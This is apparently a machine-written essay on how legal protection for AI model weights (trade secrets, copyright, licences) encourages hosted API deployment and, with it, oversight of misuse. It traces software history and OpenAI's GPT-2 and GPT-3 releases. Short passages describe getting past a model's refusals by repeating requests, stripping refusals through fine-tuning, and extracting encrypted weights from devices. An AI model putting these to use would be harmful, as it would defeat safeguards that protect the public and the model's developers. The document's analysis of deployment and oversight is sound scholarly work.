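# How legal protection for model weights shapes API-based oversight of AI use

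## Model weights, ways of deploying them, and the laws that may protect them

Model weights are numbers, set during training, that an AI model's code uses to turn an input into an output. A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model through an interface called an API. It can also install the weights on customers' phones or servers, or publish them for anyone to download. The choice largely determines who can detect that someone is using the model for fraud and who can respond. It also affects which laws protect the company's investment, because some legal rights last only while the weights stay secret and others would survive publication.

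### What the file contains

Mechanically, a language model is a long series of multiplications and additions. Software converts the user's text into numbers, and the model's code combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, to produce a score for each word fragment that could come next. Training runs this calculation over huge amounts of text and adjusts each weight in whatever direction makes the scores more accurate. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the entry for California's law on advanced models in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a model weight in much the same way, as a number in the model that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs.

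The individual numbers in a model's weights mean nothing to a reader, but together they make up most of the product. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a perfect copy works exactly as the original does. The code needed to run the model is short by comparison, and competitors usually have something equivalent. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and whoever copies the file avoids that expense. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in rented data centres, warns that a competitor could reuse the stolen model, retrain it or sell access to it "at negligible marginal cost".

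"Negligible" is probably too strong. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a thief must still pay for the computers that run the model, and that for anyone serving as many users as a leading company does, this could cost far more than training the stolen model did. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest published models need so much hardware and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. These costs matter more for a would-be rival company than for a fraudster, who needs little computation. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a test run of 100 million tokens (word fragments) cost an estimated $1.19 at the list prices of the Chinese developer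 DeepSeek. A few thousand scam emails would use a small part of those tokens.

### Four forms of deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels of access, from those outsiders cannot access at all to those whose weights, data and code are all free to download. Several of the closed levels differ only in whether the customer may chat through an app, send requests by API, or fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). The weights stay on the provider's servers in each case, so all of these are called hosted models here. The scale has no level for closed models whose weights leave the provider's servers. This happens with on-device models, which are stored on the user's own phone or computer, and with customer-hosted deployments, in which a business runs a closed model on servers it controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone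 can download, whatever the licence.

Suppose someone asks for fifty emails that pose as a bank and urge the recipients to confirm their passwords.

If the model is hosted, the request travels to the provider's servers, where the provider's software normally handles it in readable form. The provider can filter both the request and the answer, and the model may decline a request that passes the filter because its developer trained it to. The request usually arrives under an account, which the provider can close. The provider can also correct a weakness for every customer at once, or take the model offline. Providers may not do all of this well, and Tse and colleagues note that hosts see little of what customers do with a model downstream. A single email imitating a bank, for example, could be meant for fraud or for a staff training course.

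With an on-device model, the same request does not have to leave the phone. Trained refusals and any filter built into the app still work, but the company does not learn of the attempt unless the app reports it. The developer's updates will not reach a phone that stays offline. The user also has the file containing the weights. The developer may well have encrypted it, but the phone has to decrypt it to run the model, which gives a skilled owner a chance to extract the weights.

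When a customer hosts the model, the customer rather than the developer sees how it is used. Say the person asking is an employee of an insurance company that runs the model itself to keep confidential documents in house. The insurer's administrators can log the request, block it and suspend the employee. The developer learns of any of this only if the contract or the software provides for reports. The developer can still keep some control over the weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes one method, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed area of an authorised chip. This is a form of confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data and programs encrypted while they run, so that the machine's own operator cannot read them. A developer that controls the key could cut off the whole insurer by withholding it. But this method sends no prompts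 back to the developer, so a developer can protect its weights quite well without seeing how they are used.

With an open-weight model, the would-be fraudster downloads the file and runs it wherever they like. The developer receives no request and has no account to close. The model may refuse, but not very reliably. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally declined, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Download sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but nobody can recall copies already saved.

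| Form | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompt | Who can refuse it | Who can cut off the user | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The provider | The provider | The provider, through filters and training | The provider | The provider, for everyone at once |
| On-device | The user, often in locked form | The user alone, unless the app reports back | The developer, but only through training and filters installed beforehand | The developer, if the app needs an account or a key | The developer, for new downloads and for devices that accept updates |
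| Customer-hosted | The customer, often in locked form | The customer | The customer, through its own filters; the developer, through training | The customer; the developer can cut off only the customer as a whole | The developer, if the contract or the lock allows it |
| Open-weight | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; users can remove trained refusals | Nobody, unless a hosting company runs the copy for the user | Nobody, once copies exist |

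The last row needs a qualification because many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and these companies can see and refuse prompts much as the provider of a closed model can. But with an open-weight model, a user whom one host turns away can go to another host or run the model at home.

### Trade secret law

The main American trade secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its definition of a trade secret, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers nearly any business or technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily work it out by proper means. No office registers trade secrets, and their protection has no fixed term.

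The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets a similar test with three requirements: the information is not generally known or readily accessible to people who deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, traces this wording almost verbatim to TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which is why the EU and US tests look so alike.

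Unpublished weights seem to fit comfortably within trade secret law. They are valuable because rivals don't have them, and a rival would pay a great deal for a file it could use the next day. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy, in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), observes that AI companies already treat their unreleased weights as trade secrets, and that courts give great deference to protective measures such as passwords and terms of use. Lawyers at the American firm Sidley Austin, writing in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), add tiered access, encryption and monitoring for attempts to extract the model. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, suggests that secrecy could work particularly well where only the system's output leaves the organisation, which is roughly the case with a hosted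 model.

A company that guards its secret by checking who has logged in and watching for suspicious patterns of queries has much of what it would need to detect misuse such as the bank emails. But both statutes call for reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and a developer could take those measures without ever looking for fraud.

Dubey explains that information can remain a trade secret even when a limited circle of people knows it. A developer can therefore give an insurer a locked copy of its weights under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. It is less clear whether protection survives when locked copies are on millions of phones, which depends on how good the lock is and what the users have agreed to. Once anyone can download the weights, they are generally available and no longer meet the definition of a trade secret.

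Congress and the EU legislature also left deliberate gaps in the protection. The law forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, which the American definition lists as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy, and espionage "through electronic or other means". People who later use or disclose the secret are also liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it was acquired this way. Independent discovery is lawful, so a rival may train its own model to the same standard. Reverse engineering, which means examining a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works, is also lawful. The directive expressly permits the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is on the market or lawfully in someone's possession, such as a phone with a model inside. Customers of a hosted model can study its answers, but they don't have the model file to examine.

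Developers try to close the gap with contracts that forbid reverse engineering, which EU and US law may treat differently. Under the preamble to the EU directive, reverse engineering is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though national or EU law can limit such agreements. The American definition of "improper means" excludes reverse engineering and does not mention contracts that forbid it. According to a Rutgers summary of Hrdy's research, some older software cases suggest that a user who breaks a contractual ban on reverse engineering commits misappropriation as well as breach of contract, which would extend liability to third parties who never signed the contract. Hrdy argues that the federal statute should override state law that treats such a breach as misappropriation. If Hrdy is right, putting a model on users' devices is riskier for a developer than its terms of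 service suggest.

### Copyright, licences and contracts

Copyright protects original expression by a human author, such as a novel or a program's source code, from being copied without permission. It does not protect ideas, methods or functions. According to WIPO, a competitor can therefore generally see what a program does and write its own code to do the same thing without infringing copyright.

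Copyright does not depend on secrecy, so if weights were protected by it, a developer could publish the file and still control who copied it and on what conditions. It is doubtful that weights qualify, because training rather than a human author produces the numbers, and Sidley Austin's lawyers knew of no American decision by mid-2026 that had squarely recognised such a right. Lawyers at the French firm Dreyfus find the position in Europe similarly uncertain. They also doubt that the EU's database right fits, because a trained model does not contain records that anyone can look up one by one. Patents offer little for the weights themselves, since Sidley Austin's lawyers expect bare numerical values to fall outside the categories of patentable things, and an applicant has to disclose the invention.

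The doubt about copyright also applies to licences. A licence is permission to do what a legal right would otherwise forbid. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that open-source licences, which let anyone use and adapt a program, are at their core copyright licences. If model weights have no copyright, such a licence permits nothing new, because people were already free to copy the file.

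What may remain is a contract. Terms of service are a contract between provider and user, and they can forbid almost anything lawful to forbid, whether or not an intellectual property right stands behind them. Their weakness is that they bind only the people who agreed to them. Imagine that Ana downloads a set of weights, accepts terms that prohibit fraud, and passes the file to Ben, who accepts nothing. Ben writes the bank emails. If the developer holds a copyright, Ben has copied the file without permission and the developer can sue Ben for infringement. If it holds only a contract, it may have a claim against Ana, and it has no contractual claim against Ben at all. Trade secret law, which can reach a third party like Ben, is no help once the developer has published the file. (Fraud is a crime in any case, but that is for the police and the victims to pursue.)

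The same weakness matters much less with a hosted model, because everyone who opens an account has to accept the terms, and a provider that finds a breach can close the account without going to court.

### The hypothesis

These rules may help explain why so much AI runs behind an API. Where the strongest legal protection for weights depends on secrecy, a developer has a reason to keep the weights private and run the model itself, which also lets it monitor how the model is used. If this hypothesis is right, the monitoring of AI misuse depends partly on a side effect of intellectual property law.

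Before the current models existed, the law professor Jeanne Fromer made an argument close to the legal half of this hypothesis. In *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, Fromer (2019) argued that remote servers and machine learning had put software largely beyond reverse engineering, making trade secret protection stronger than its built-in limits were meant to allow. Fromer was worried about competition and later invention, while the hypothesis concerns how the same concentration of control affects the supervision of users.

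There are good reasons to doubt that the law has much influence on whether developers release their weights. A developer might keep its weights private for safety or because a rival with the file could undercut it, and these motives are hard to distinguish. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind gives misuse and intellectual property in the same sentence as reasons for securing weights. Some companies also publish their weights despite weak legal protection. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) describes large incentives for owners to keep weights private, except for those with an open-weight commercial strategy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI among the companies that have released weights. The legal incentive is therefore at most one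 factor among several. There would be evidence that it matters if a developer chose differently where the law differs, or said that it kept a model back because it could not otherwise protect it.

The link between keeping the weights file and monitoring its use is technically firmer, but a company that can monitor use may not do so. The link also fails for the locked copy on the insurer's servers, which remains a trade secret even though the developer can't see how it is used. Secrecy can also keep information from everyone except the developer. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish documents on how they manage catastrophic risks, but it lets them redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets if they describe the character of the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

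## How software moved from distributed copies to hosted services, 1950s to 2018

Long before anyone sold access to a language model, software companies had to decide whether to give customers copies of their products. For several decades most did, and the laws they relied on changed with what the customer received.

### Software that came with the machine

In the 1950s and 1960s, a business that acquired a computer usually got its programs from the manufacturer with the machine, or wrote or commissioned its own. *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (Katyal, 2019) explains why this arrangement needed little intellectual property law. The manufacturer made its money on the hardware, which it could patent, and it dealt with known customers under individual contracts, so a confidentiality clause could protect any secrets in the programs. Programmers also shared a lot of code, because much operating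 system work took place in universities and corporate research labs where few people tried to establish who owned what.

From the 1960s, time-sharing companies let customers without their own computer connect a terminal by telephone line to a large computer that many customers used at once, with programs and storage included. The Computer History Museum regards this as a direct forerunner of cloud computing. Time-sharing began to decline in the early 1980s, according to IBM's history page *time sharing*, as microprocessors became cheap and powerful enough for one person to have a whole computer. Falling hardware prices, rather than any change in the law, seem to have ended this early period of hosted software.

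### Source code, object code and copyright

By the end of the 1970s, packages on general sale made up about half of the software organisations used. A company selling the same program to thousands of customers could not negotiate a confidentiality agreement with each one, but it could supply the program in a form that hardly anyone could read.

Programmers write source code, where an instruction might mean "if the balance is below zero, add a fee". A program called a compiler translates this into object code, the ones and zeroes that the machine executes. The translation generally discards details that help a person follow the program, such as the programmer's comments and the names of quantities. *End User Liability for Software Developed with Trade Secrets* (Patterson, 2011) describes the reverse process, decompiling, as difficult and imperfect, and more so as programs become more complex.

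A patient engineer can still work out what a program does from its object code, which has to contain every instruction the machine will follow. Programmers have established techniques for recovering an approximation of the source code, as Fromer notes, and trade secret law generally allows a customer to use them. A company that sold object code therefore relied on this work being too tedious for most rivals.

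Copyright addressed the simpler threat of someone copying the program. The US Copyright Office began registering programs in the mid-1960s, though it doubted whether they qualified, and asked applicants to deposit the full source code. Companies feared this would expose their secrets, and Katyal reports only about 1,200 registrations between 1966 and 1978. Congress amended the law in 1980, after a national commission recommended copyright as the best form of protection.

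The courts soon had to decide whether copyright covered object code. Franklin, a rival computer maker, had copied Apple's operating system word for word and argued that copyright did not cover code that no human was meant to read. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), the appeals court disagreed, pointing out that the statute's definition of literary works includes works expressed in numbers.

In 1989 the Copyright Office relaxed its deposit rule to let applicants submit the first and last 25 pages of source code with the secret parts blocked out. Unlike a novelist, who has to show readers the words to sell the book, a software company could now sell a program and hold its copyright while keeping the source code to itself.

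### Licences on copies in customers' hands

Sellers also used licences to limit what customers did with their copies. In 1983 IBM began restricting the distribution of its operating systems' source code and requiring customers to promise not to reverse engineer the programs. Many companies followed. The terms for mass-market products came inside the box or appeared on screen during installation.

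A lawyers' guide on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish, explains why these documents call the transaction a licence and not a sale. Someone who owns a copy of a copyrighted work may normally resell it, and the owner of a copy of a program may also make the copies needed to run it. If the seller keeps ownership of the copy and only licenses it, the customer does not get those rights.

The leading American case is *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010). Timothy Vernor bought used copies of the design program AutoCAD from an architecture firm and offered them on eBay. Autodesk's licence barred the firm from transferring them without permission, but Vernor had never agreed to it. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Vernor could not lawfully resell the copies because the firm was only a licensee and had no ownership to transfer. Because Autodesk held a copyright, it could enforce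 the restriction against someone outside the contract. Ben, who received model weights from Ana without accepting any terms, would be in Vernor's position only if copyright also protected the weights.

Even a valid licence is hard to enforce if the seller cannot see what customers do. Autodesk could find Vernor's copies because they were on public sale. If a company had decompiled AutoCAD in its own office, Autodesk would have had no similar way to find out.

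### Hosting, where the customer gets no copy

The internet made remote computing attractive again. Salesforce, launched in 1999, let sales staff manage customer records through a program that ran on Salesforce's computers. *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service*, published in Communications of the ACM, counts it among the first and most successful companies of this kind. Services such as Gmail and Google Docs also moved email and word processing to the provider's servers.

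The customer of a hosted service sends in data and receives a result, while most of the code stays on the provider's servers. A rival who wants to know how a hosted program predicts which customers are about to cancel can open an account, enter invented customer records and study the predictions, but has no object code to decompile. The contractual ban on reverse engineering therefore matters much less than it did for distributed copies.

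The JD Supra guide recommends hosting as a way to keep software a trade secret, which is some evidence that the law can influence how companies deploy a product. But software companies moved to hosting even though copyright already covered their programs, and they had commercial reasons to move, such as collecting subscriptions and fixing a fault once for every customer. AI developers might therefore have kept their models on their own servers even if copyright protected weights as securely as it protects AutoCAD.

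Hosting also let providers see much more of what their customers were doing. A company that sold a word processor on a disk would not normally learn that a customer was using it to forge invoices. If the word processor is hosted, the forged invoices are stored on the provider's servers, whether or not anyone there looks at them.

### The Affero licence

Hosting created a gap in open-source licensing. In the early 1980s AT&T began threatening to sue over its rights in the Unix operating system, and Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, responded by starting the Free Software Foundation. The foundation's General Public License (GPL) uses copyright to keep programs open. Anyone may copy and change a GPL program, but anyone who distributes a changed version must supply its source code and license it on the same terms. Programmers call this copyleft.

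The GPL requires people to share source code only when they distribute a copy of the program. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* gives the example of a developer who improves a GPL program and runs it on a server without releasing it. The public can use the improved version, but the developer does not have to share its source code.

The company Affero (2002) published the first licence meant to close this gap, a modified GPL issued with the foundation's permission. The added clause was fairly narrow and applied only if the original program let people using it over a network request the source code. Anyone who modified such a program had to keep that feature and offer those users the modified code.

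The Free Software Foundation released its own version, the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3*, on 19 November 2007. The license still treats network use as different from distribution, so "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" does not count as conveying a copy. Section 13 therefore separately requires anyone who modifies the program to offer the modified source code, free of charge, to everyone who uses that version remotely. *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* (2007) explains that the drafters deliberately covered every kind of network interaction so that new ways of using software would not open new loopholes. The requirement would presumably apply to requests through an API.

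This solution depends on copyright. Under section 9 of the licence, anyone who modifies or distributes the program is taken to have accepted the conditions, because doing either without permission would infringe copyright. A similar licence for model weights would lack that basis if copyright does not cover weights.

The GNU Project also admits that having the source code does not let users control someone else's server or find out what other software there is examining their data. The project considers it unjust for people to do their own computing on a server they do not control, and advises them to refuse such services. The operator's control of the server, to which the project objects, also makes oversight through an API possible.

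### Fromer's case that protection became excessive

Trade secret law was supposed to be fairly weak. In *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court allowed it to exist alongside patent law partly because it expected few inventors with a patentable invention to choose secrecy instead. The court wrote that a patent acts as a barrier, while trade secret law "functions relatively as a sieve". The law allowed independent discovery and reverse engineering, and it let employees who changed jobs take their general knowledge and skill with them, though not the specific secret.

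Fromer considers these limits essential because they let others compete with an invention and build on it. The inventor still has a reward, because a rival usually has to spend time and money to learn the secret. In a 2019 article, Fromer argued that three changes in computing had largely removed the limits without any change in the law.

With cloud computing, customers no longer received a program's object code, so they could not reverse engineer it. Machine learning then made data and trained models the most valuable parts of many programs. Few rivals could afford to collect the same data, which made independent discovery unlikely, and a company could keep both the data and the model secret. In Fromer's view, customers also could not reconstruct the data from the model, because the model did not contain it. Automation further reduced the number of people who could take knowledge to a competitor,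 for example by replacing customer service workers with software.

With the limits gone, a secret could in practice last forever. Fromer expected this to slow later invention and keep new companies out, and pointed to the previous few decades, when software companies relied little on trade secrecy and the industry innovated rapidly. That comparison is suggestive at best, because cheaper computers and the spread of the internet would also have encouraged innovation then.

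Fromer's point about reverse engineering fits today's AI developers well, although the article acknowledges that outsiders had reconstructed some simple models from the models' answers to queries. Independent development has turned out to be easier than the article suggests, since several companies have trained language models of similar ability. The people who train these models also change employers, so automation has not yet stopped secrets from leaving with employees. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, which makes the data a little less secure than Fromer assumed.

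Fromer's discussion of remedies bears most directly on why companies host their software. She warns that abolishing trade secret protection for these technologies would not make the secrets public. Companies might invent less or apply for patents, but they might also spend more on guarding what they had. One purpose of trade secret law is to make extreme precautions unnecessary. In a 1970 case, the court held that photographers who flew over a chemical plant DuPont was building had used improper means. Had flying over been allowed, DuPont would have had to put a roof over the whole construction site to protect its secrets.

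Hosting a model already helps keep its weights secret. If trade secret law became weaker, a developer would probably have even more reason to keep the weights on its own servers. Trade secret law discourages publication because protection ends when the secret comes out, however strong it was beforehand.

Fromer also considers compelling companies to disclose their secrets or to license them at a set price. Either could reduce the incentive to invent, and a government cannot demand a secret it does not know exists. Competition law is another option. Fromer recommends targeting any reform narrowly, partly because the industry might change again and solve the problem itself.

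### Katyal on secret code that governs people

Fromer emphasises technology, while Katyal blames the law's failure to settle how it protects software. Companies relied first on contracts and secrecy, then on copyright, and later increasingly on patents. Courts narrowed copyright by separating a program's protected expression from its unprotected ideas and functions, and in 2014 the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made software patents harder to obtain. Throughout, a company could hold several kinds of protection at once, and none required it to publish its full source code, so secrecy was the safest choice whatever the courts did next.

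Katyal is most concerned about people whose votes or liberty depend on the code. In 2005 the voting machine company Diebold withdrew from North Carolina rather than comply with a law requiring it to deposit its source code with a state-approved agent. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to make the maker of TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples, disclose its code to a murder defendant, because it found that the defendant had not shown a need for it. Yet errors in the code of another DNA program, STRmix, had materially changed the match statistics in more than 60 cases. Defence teams can now examine STRmix's code.

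In a Nebraska drink-driving case, the defendant could not get the breath-testing device's code because the manufacturer, not the state, had it. Katyal reports that in at least one other case the authorities avoided taking possession of source code so they would not have to give it to the defence.

Trade secret law was developed to resolve disputes that typically involved a departing employee or a competitor. In these disputes, the people asking for the code want to check it, not to sell a rival product. Katyal proposes "controlled disclosure", which would let them check it on restricted terms. The argument for disclosure is strongest where other evidence of a program's reliability is poor. TrueAllele's maker had given defence experts its method and the underlying mathematics, and maintained that this was enough, but code can contain mistakes even when the formula it implements is correct.

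A company can keep its software from the public without hosting it, as it did with the breath-testing device that police held. Hosting lets the provider see more of what its users do, but it makes outside scrutiny of the provider even harder because there is no device to test independently.

### How far model weights resemble software

The comparison between AI models and software works well for hosted products, because the customer gets no copy of either. By 2019 Amazon, Google and Microsoft were selling access to vision, speech and language models through APIs. Fromer thought this might help competition by giving every company the same tools. The article also notes that providers might learn how to improve the product from the same customer requests that can reveal fraud.

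The comparison between software and model weights becomes weaker once copies are distributed. A customer who buys object code does not get the source code, which is usually the more valuable secret. Courts have accepted that the source code can remain a trade secret even when millions of people own the program, as long as they cannot readily work it out. Weights have no equivalent readable source. The training data and training code are separate secrets, but a phone owner who extracts the weights from the device can run and retrain the model without either.

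A California decision shows why this difference could matter in court. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), which Patterson analyses, the software company CSI had built a product using source code stolen from Silvaco, and Intel bought the product as object code. The court held that Intel neither "used" the secret source code by running the program nor acquired knowledge of it. A federal court in Utah had taken a conflicting view in 2007. A customer who sends requests to a service built on stolen weights would probably have a better defence than Intel, because the customer never held a copy of anything. A company that runs the stolen weights itself would find it harder to rely on *Silvaco*, because the file on its machines is the secret.

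The comparison fails most clearly on copyright. Human programmers write source code, and object code is a translation of it, so copyright covers both. *Apple v. Franklin* helps to answer the objection that weights are only numbers nobody reads, but not the objection that no human wrote them. Trade secret law does not require a human author. Campanelli makes this point in *Can ChatGPT Keep a Secret?* about the works and inventions that AI systems generate, and it seems to apply equally to weights.

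A software company could therefore sell object code to the public knowing that, even if a rival uncovered its secrets, it could still sue anyone who copied the program. A developer that distributes its model weights may have no similar claim against copiers. That gives it a stronger legal reason to host its product than most software companies had.

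## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the argument for access through an API, 2019 to 2022

In the late 2010s, researchers who built language models usually published the trained models with their papers. Google did so with BERT, which many other groups then built on. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, departed from this practice with its GPT-2 model.

### The staged release of GPT-2

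OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs, and about half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed uses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and published a version about 8% of the full size.

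OpenAI knew that other laboratories could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss when to publish such models. In May, as MIT Technology Review recounts, it changed its position and adopted what it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions and look at how people used each one before deciding on the next. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

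In the meantime, OpenAI shared the unpublished versions with outside partners. OpenAI reported that by August, researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

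These results hardly made GPT-2 look harmless. When OpenAI published the full model anyway, it explained that readers found the largest version's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already available (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The lack of observed misuse was fairly weak evidence, because anyone who had downloaded a smaller version ran it on their own machine, where OpenAI could not see the prompts. OpenAI had noticed people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but had found no cases of either, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat. It also could not reliably recognise the model's writing. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

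### Objections to withholding the model

Academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively to the February announcement. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the next day that some thought the model was nothing special and some suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

EFF, the American digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before academics could, and had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them. It also objected to OpenAI describing its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. No manufacturer can fix the public's readiness to believe fake news, so there was no obvious point to end the secrecy.

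Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) that secrecy suits destructive technologies such as chemical weapons much better than deceptive ones. Photoshop has done limited harm because everybody knows that people can fake photographs, and Zhang thought the public would learn to distrust generated text in the same way. Public distrust works better against fake news than against spam, which can be profitable even if nearly everyone recognises it. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date.

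Replication limited what delaying a release could achieve. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, though none had published a full-size model. A developer can also lose control of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service in 2022.

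*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose which partners get early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering finding.

### The API of June 2020

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. At two bytes each, they would fill about 350 gigabytes. Estimates of GPT-3's training cost in InfoQ (2020) range from $4.6 million to $12 million. OpenAI did not publish the weights. On 11 June 2020 it began offering selected customers access through an API, which took in text and returned a continuation.

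OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice in the questions and answers attached to its announcement:

- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the files. An API would bring them within reach of smaller businesses.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. It could start with a few users and broaden access over time, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to have harmful applications.

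In line with the third reason, OpenAI put each application through a mandatory production review before the customer could open it to the public. The reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be.

OpenAI worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. A website like that could have produced the fifty emails posing as a bank. A program that drafts replies for a shop's staff to check before sending would be much less useful to a fraudster. OpenAI's suggestions for making an application safer included having a person review the output, filtering it, restricting its length or topic, and monitoring how people used the application.

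OpenAI could end a customer's access if their use of the API caused, or was meant to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm. Its examples were harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It could also cut off an application that had too few safeguards against misuse by its end users, even before anyone had shown that such misuse had occurred.

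The same control let OpenAI decide who could do research on the model. Tens of thousands of people applied to its academic access programme, which began with a very small number of researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Researchers with other questions could not download the weights and would have had to wait.

### Shevlane's theory of structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, made the fullest argument for this way of releasing models in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. A developer who publishes the model file gives away both, while one who hosts the model can let people use it in certain ways without giving them the information.

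Shevlane thinks that developers cannot get the same result by choosing which information to publish. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was sometimes offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This kept some people from using the model at all, but it did not limit what anyone who found a substitute for the code could do with it. Shevlane also classes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and users could modify them freely.

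Under structured access, the developer has two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are in the software, such as a filter or a refusal the model learned in training, and others are procedures. For example, a developer who does not want its model to diagnose patients could try to remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version. The developer needs these too, because a user who can retrain the model can remove its refusals.

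The cloud suits this approach because the developer can see each request and change the rules after release. OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe, such as extracting keywords. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Shevlane describes how a customer might build a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The customer's program places each user's question below a few sample answers, one of which refuses a question about politics, and GPT-3 will probably follow the pattern. OpenAI receives the whole prompt, so it could notice if the customer later dropped the samples and turned the product into a general chatbot. It can also limit the number of requests, which makes it harder to train a copy on GPT-3's answers.

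Developers can build some of these limits into software that runs on the user's machine. They can add a second model that filters the output, or require a licence key that expires. Shevlane also collects several technical ways to resist modification:

- The developer can train a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and release only that. This hides the structure of the original, and the small model is harder to fine-tune.
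- It can add weights that leave the model's performance unchanged until someone alters them, at which point performance collapses.
- It can train the model to work well only when it receives a secret key, which a protected chip can store.

Shevlane still considers local deployment "an uphill struggle" and would use it mainly for products that cannot rely on a connection, such as self-driving cars. Even if the methods on the list protect the weights, they do not let the developer monitor use directly.

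Researchers who study how a model works internally need more than its outputs. Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. Approved researchers might also get deeper access if they promised confidentiality, though it was unclear how much they could see before they knew enough to rebuild the model. Many university laboratories also cannot afford hosting, so Shevlane proposes a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could do what with them.

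One objection to API access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules for access, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Publishing a model lets people use it as they please but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. This is a good answer to the claim that publication is inherently democratic. But in 2020 OpenAI, not a government, wrote the rules for access to its models, applied them and earned money from the customers it approved.

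### Did the law lead OpenAI to host GPT-3?

OpenAI did not mention copyright, trade secrets or any other intellectual property in its 2020 explanation. This omission proves little, because a company has little reason to publicize doubts about its legal rights. The choices OpenAI and its competitors made are more informative.

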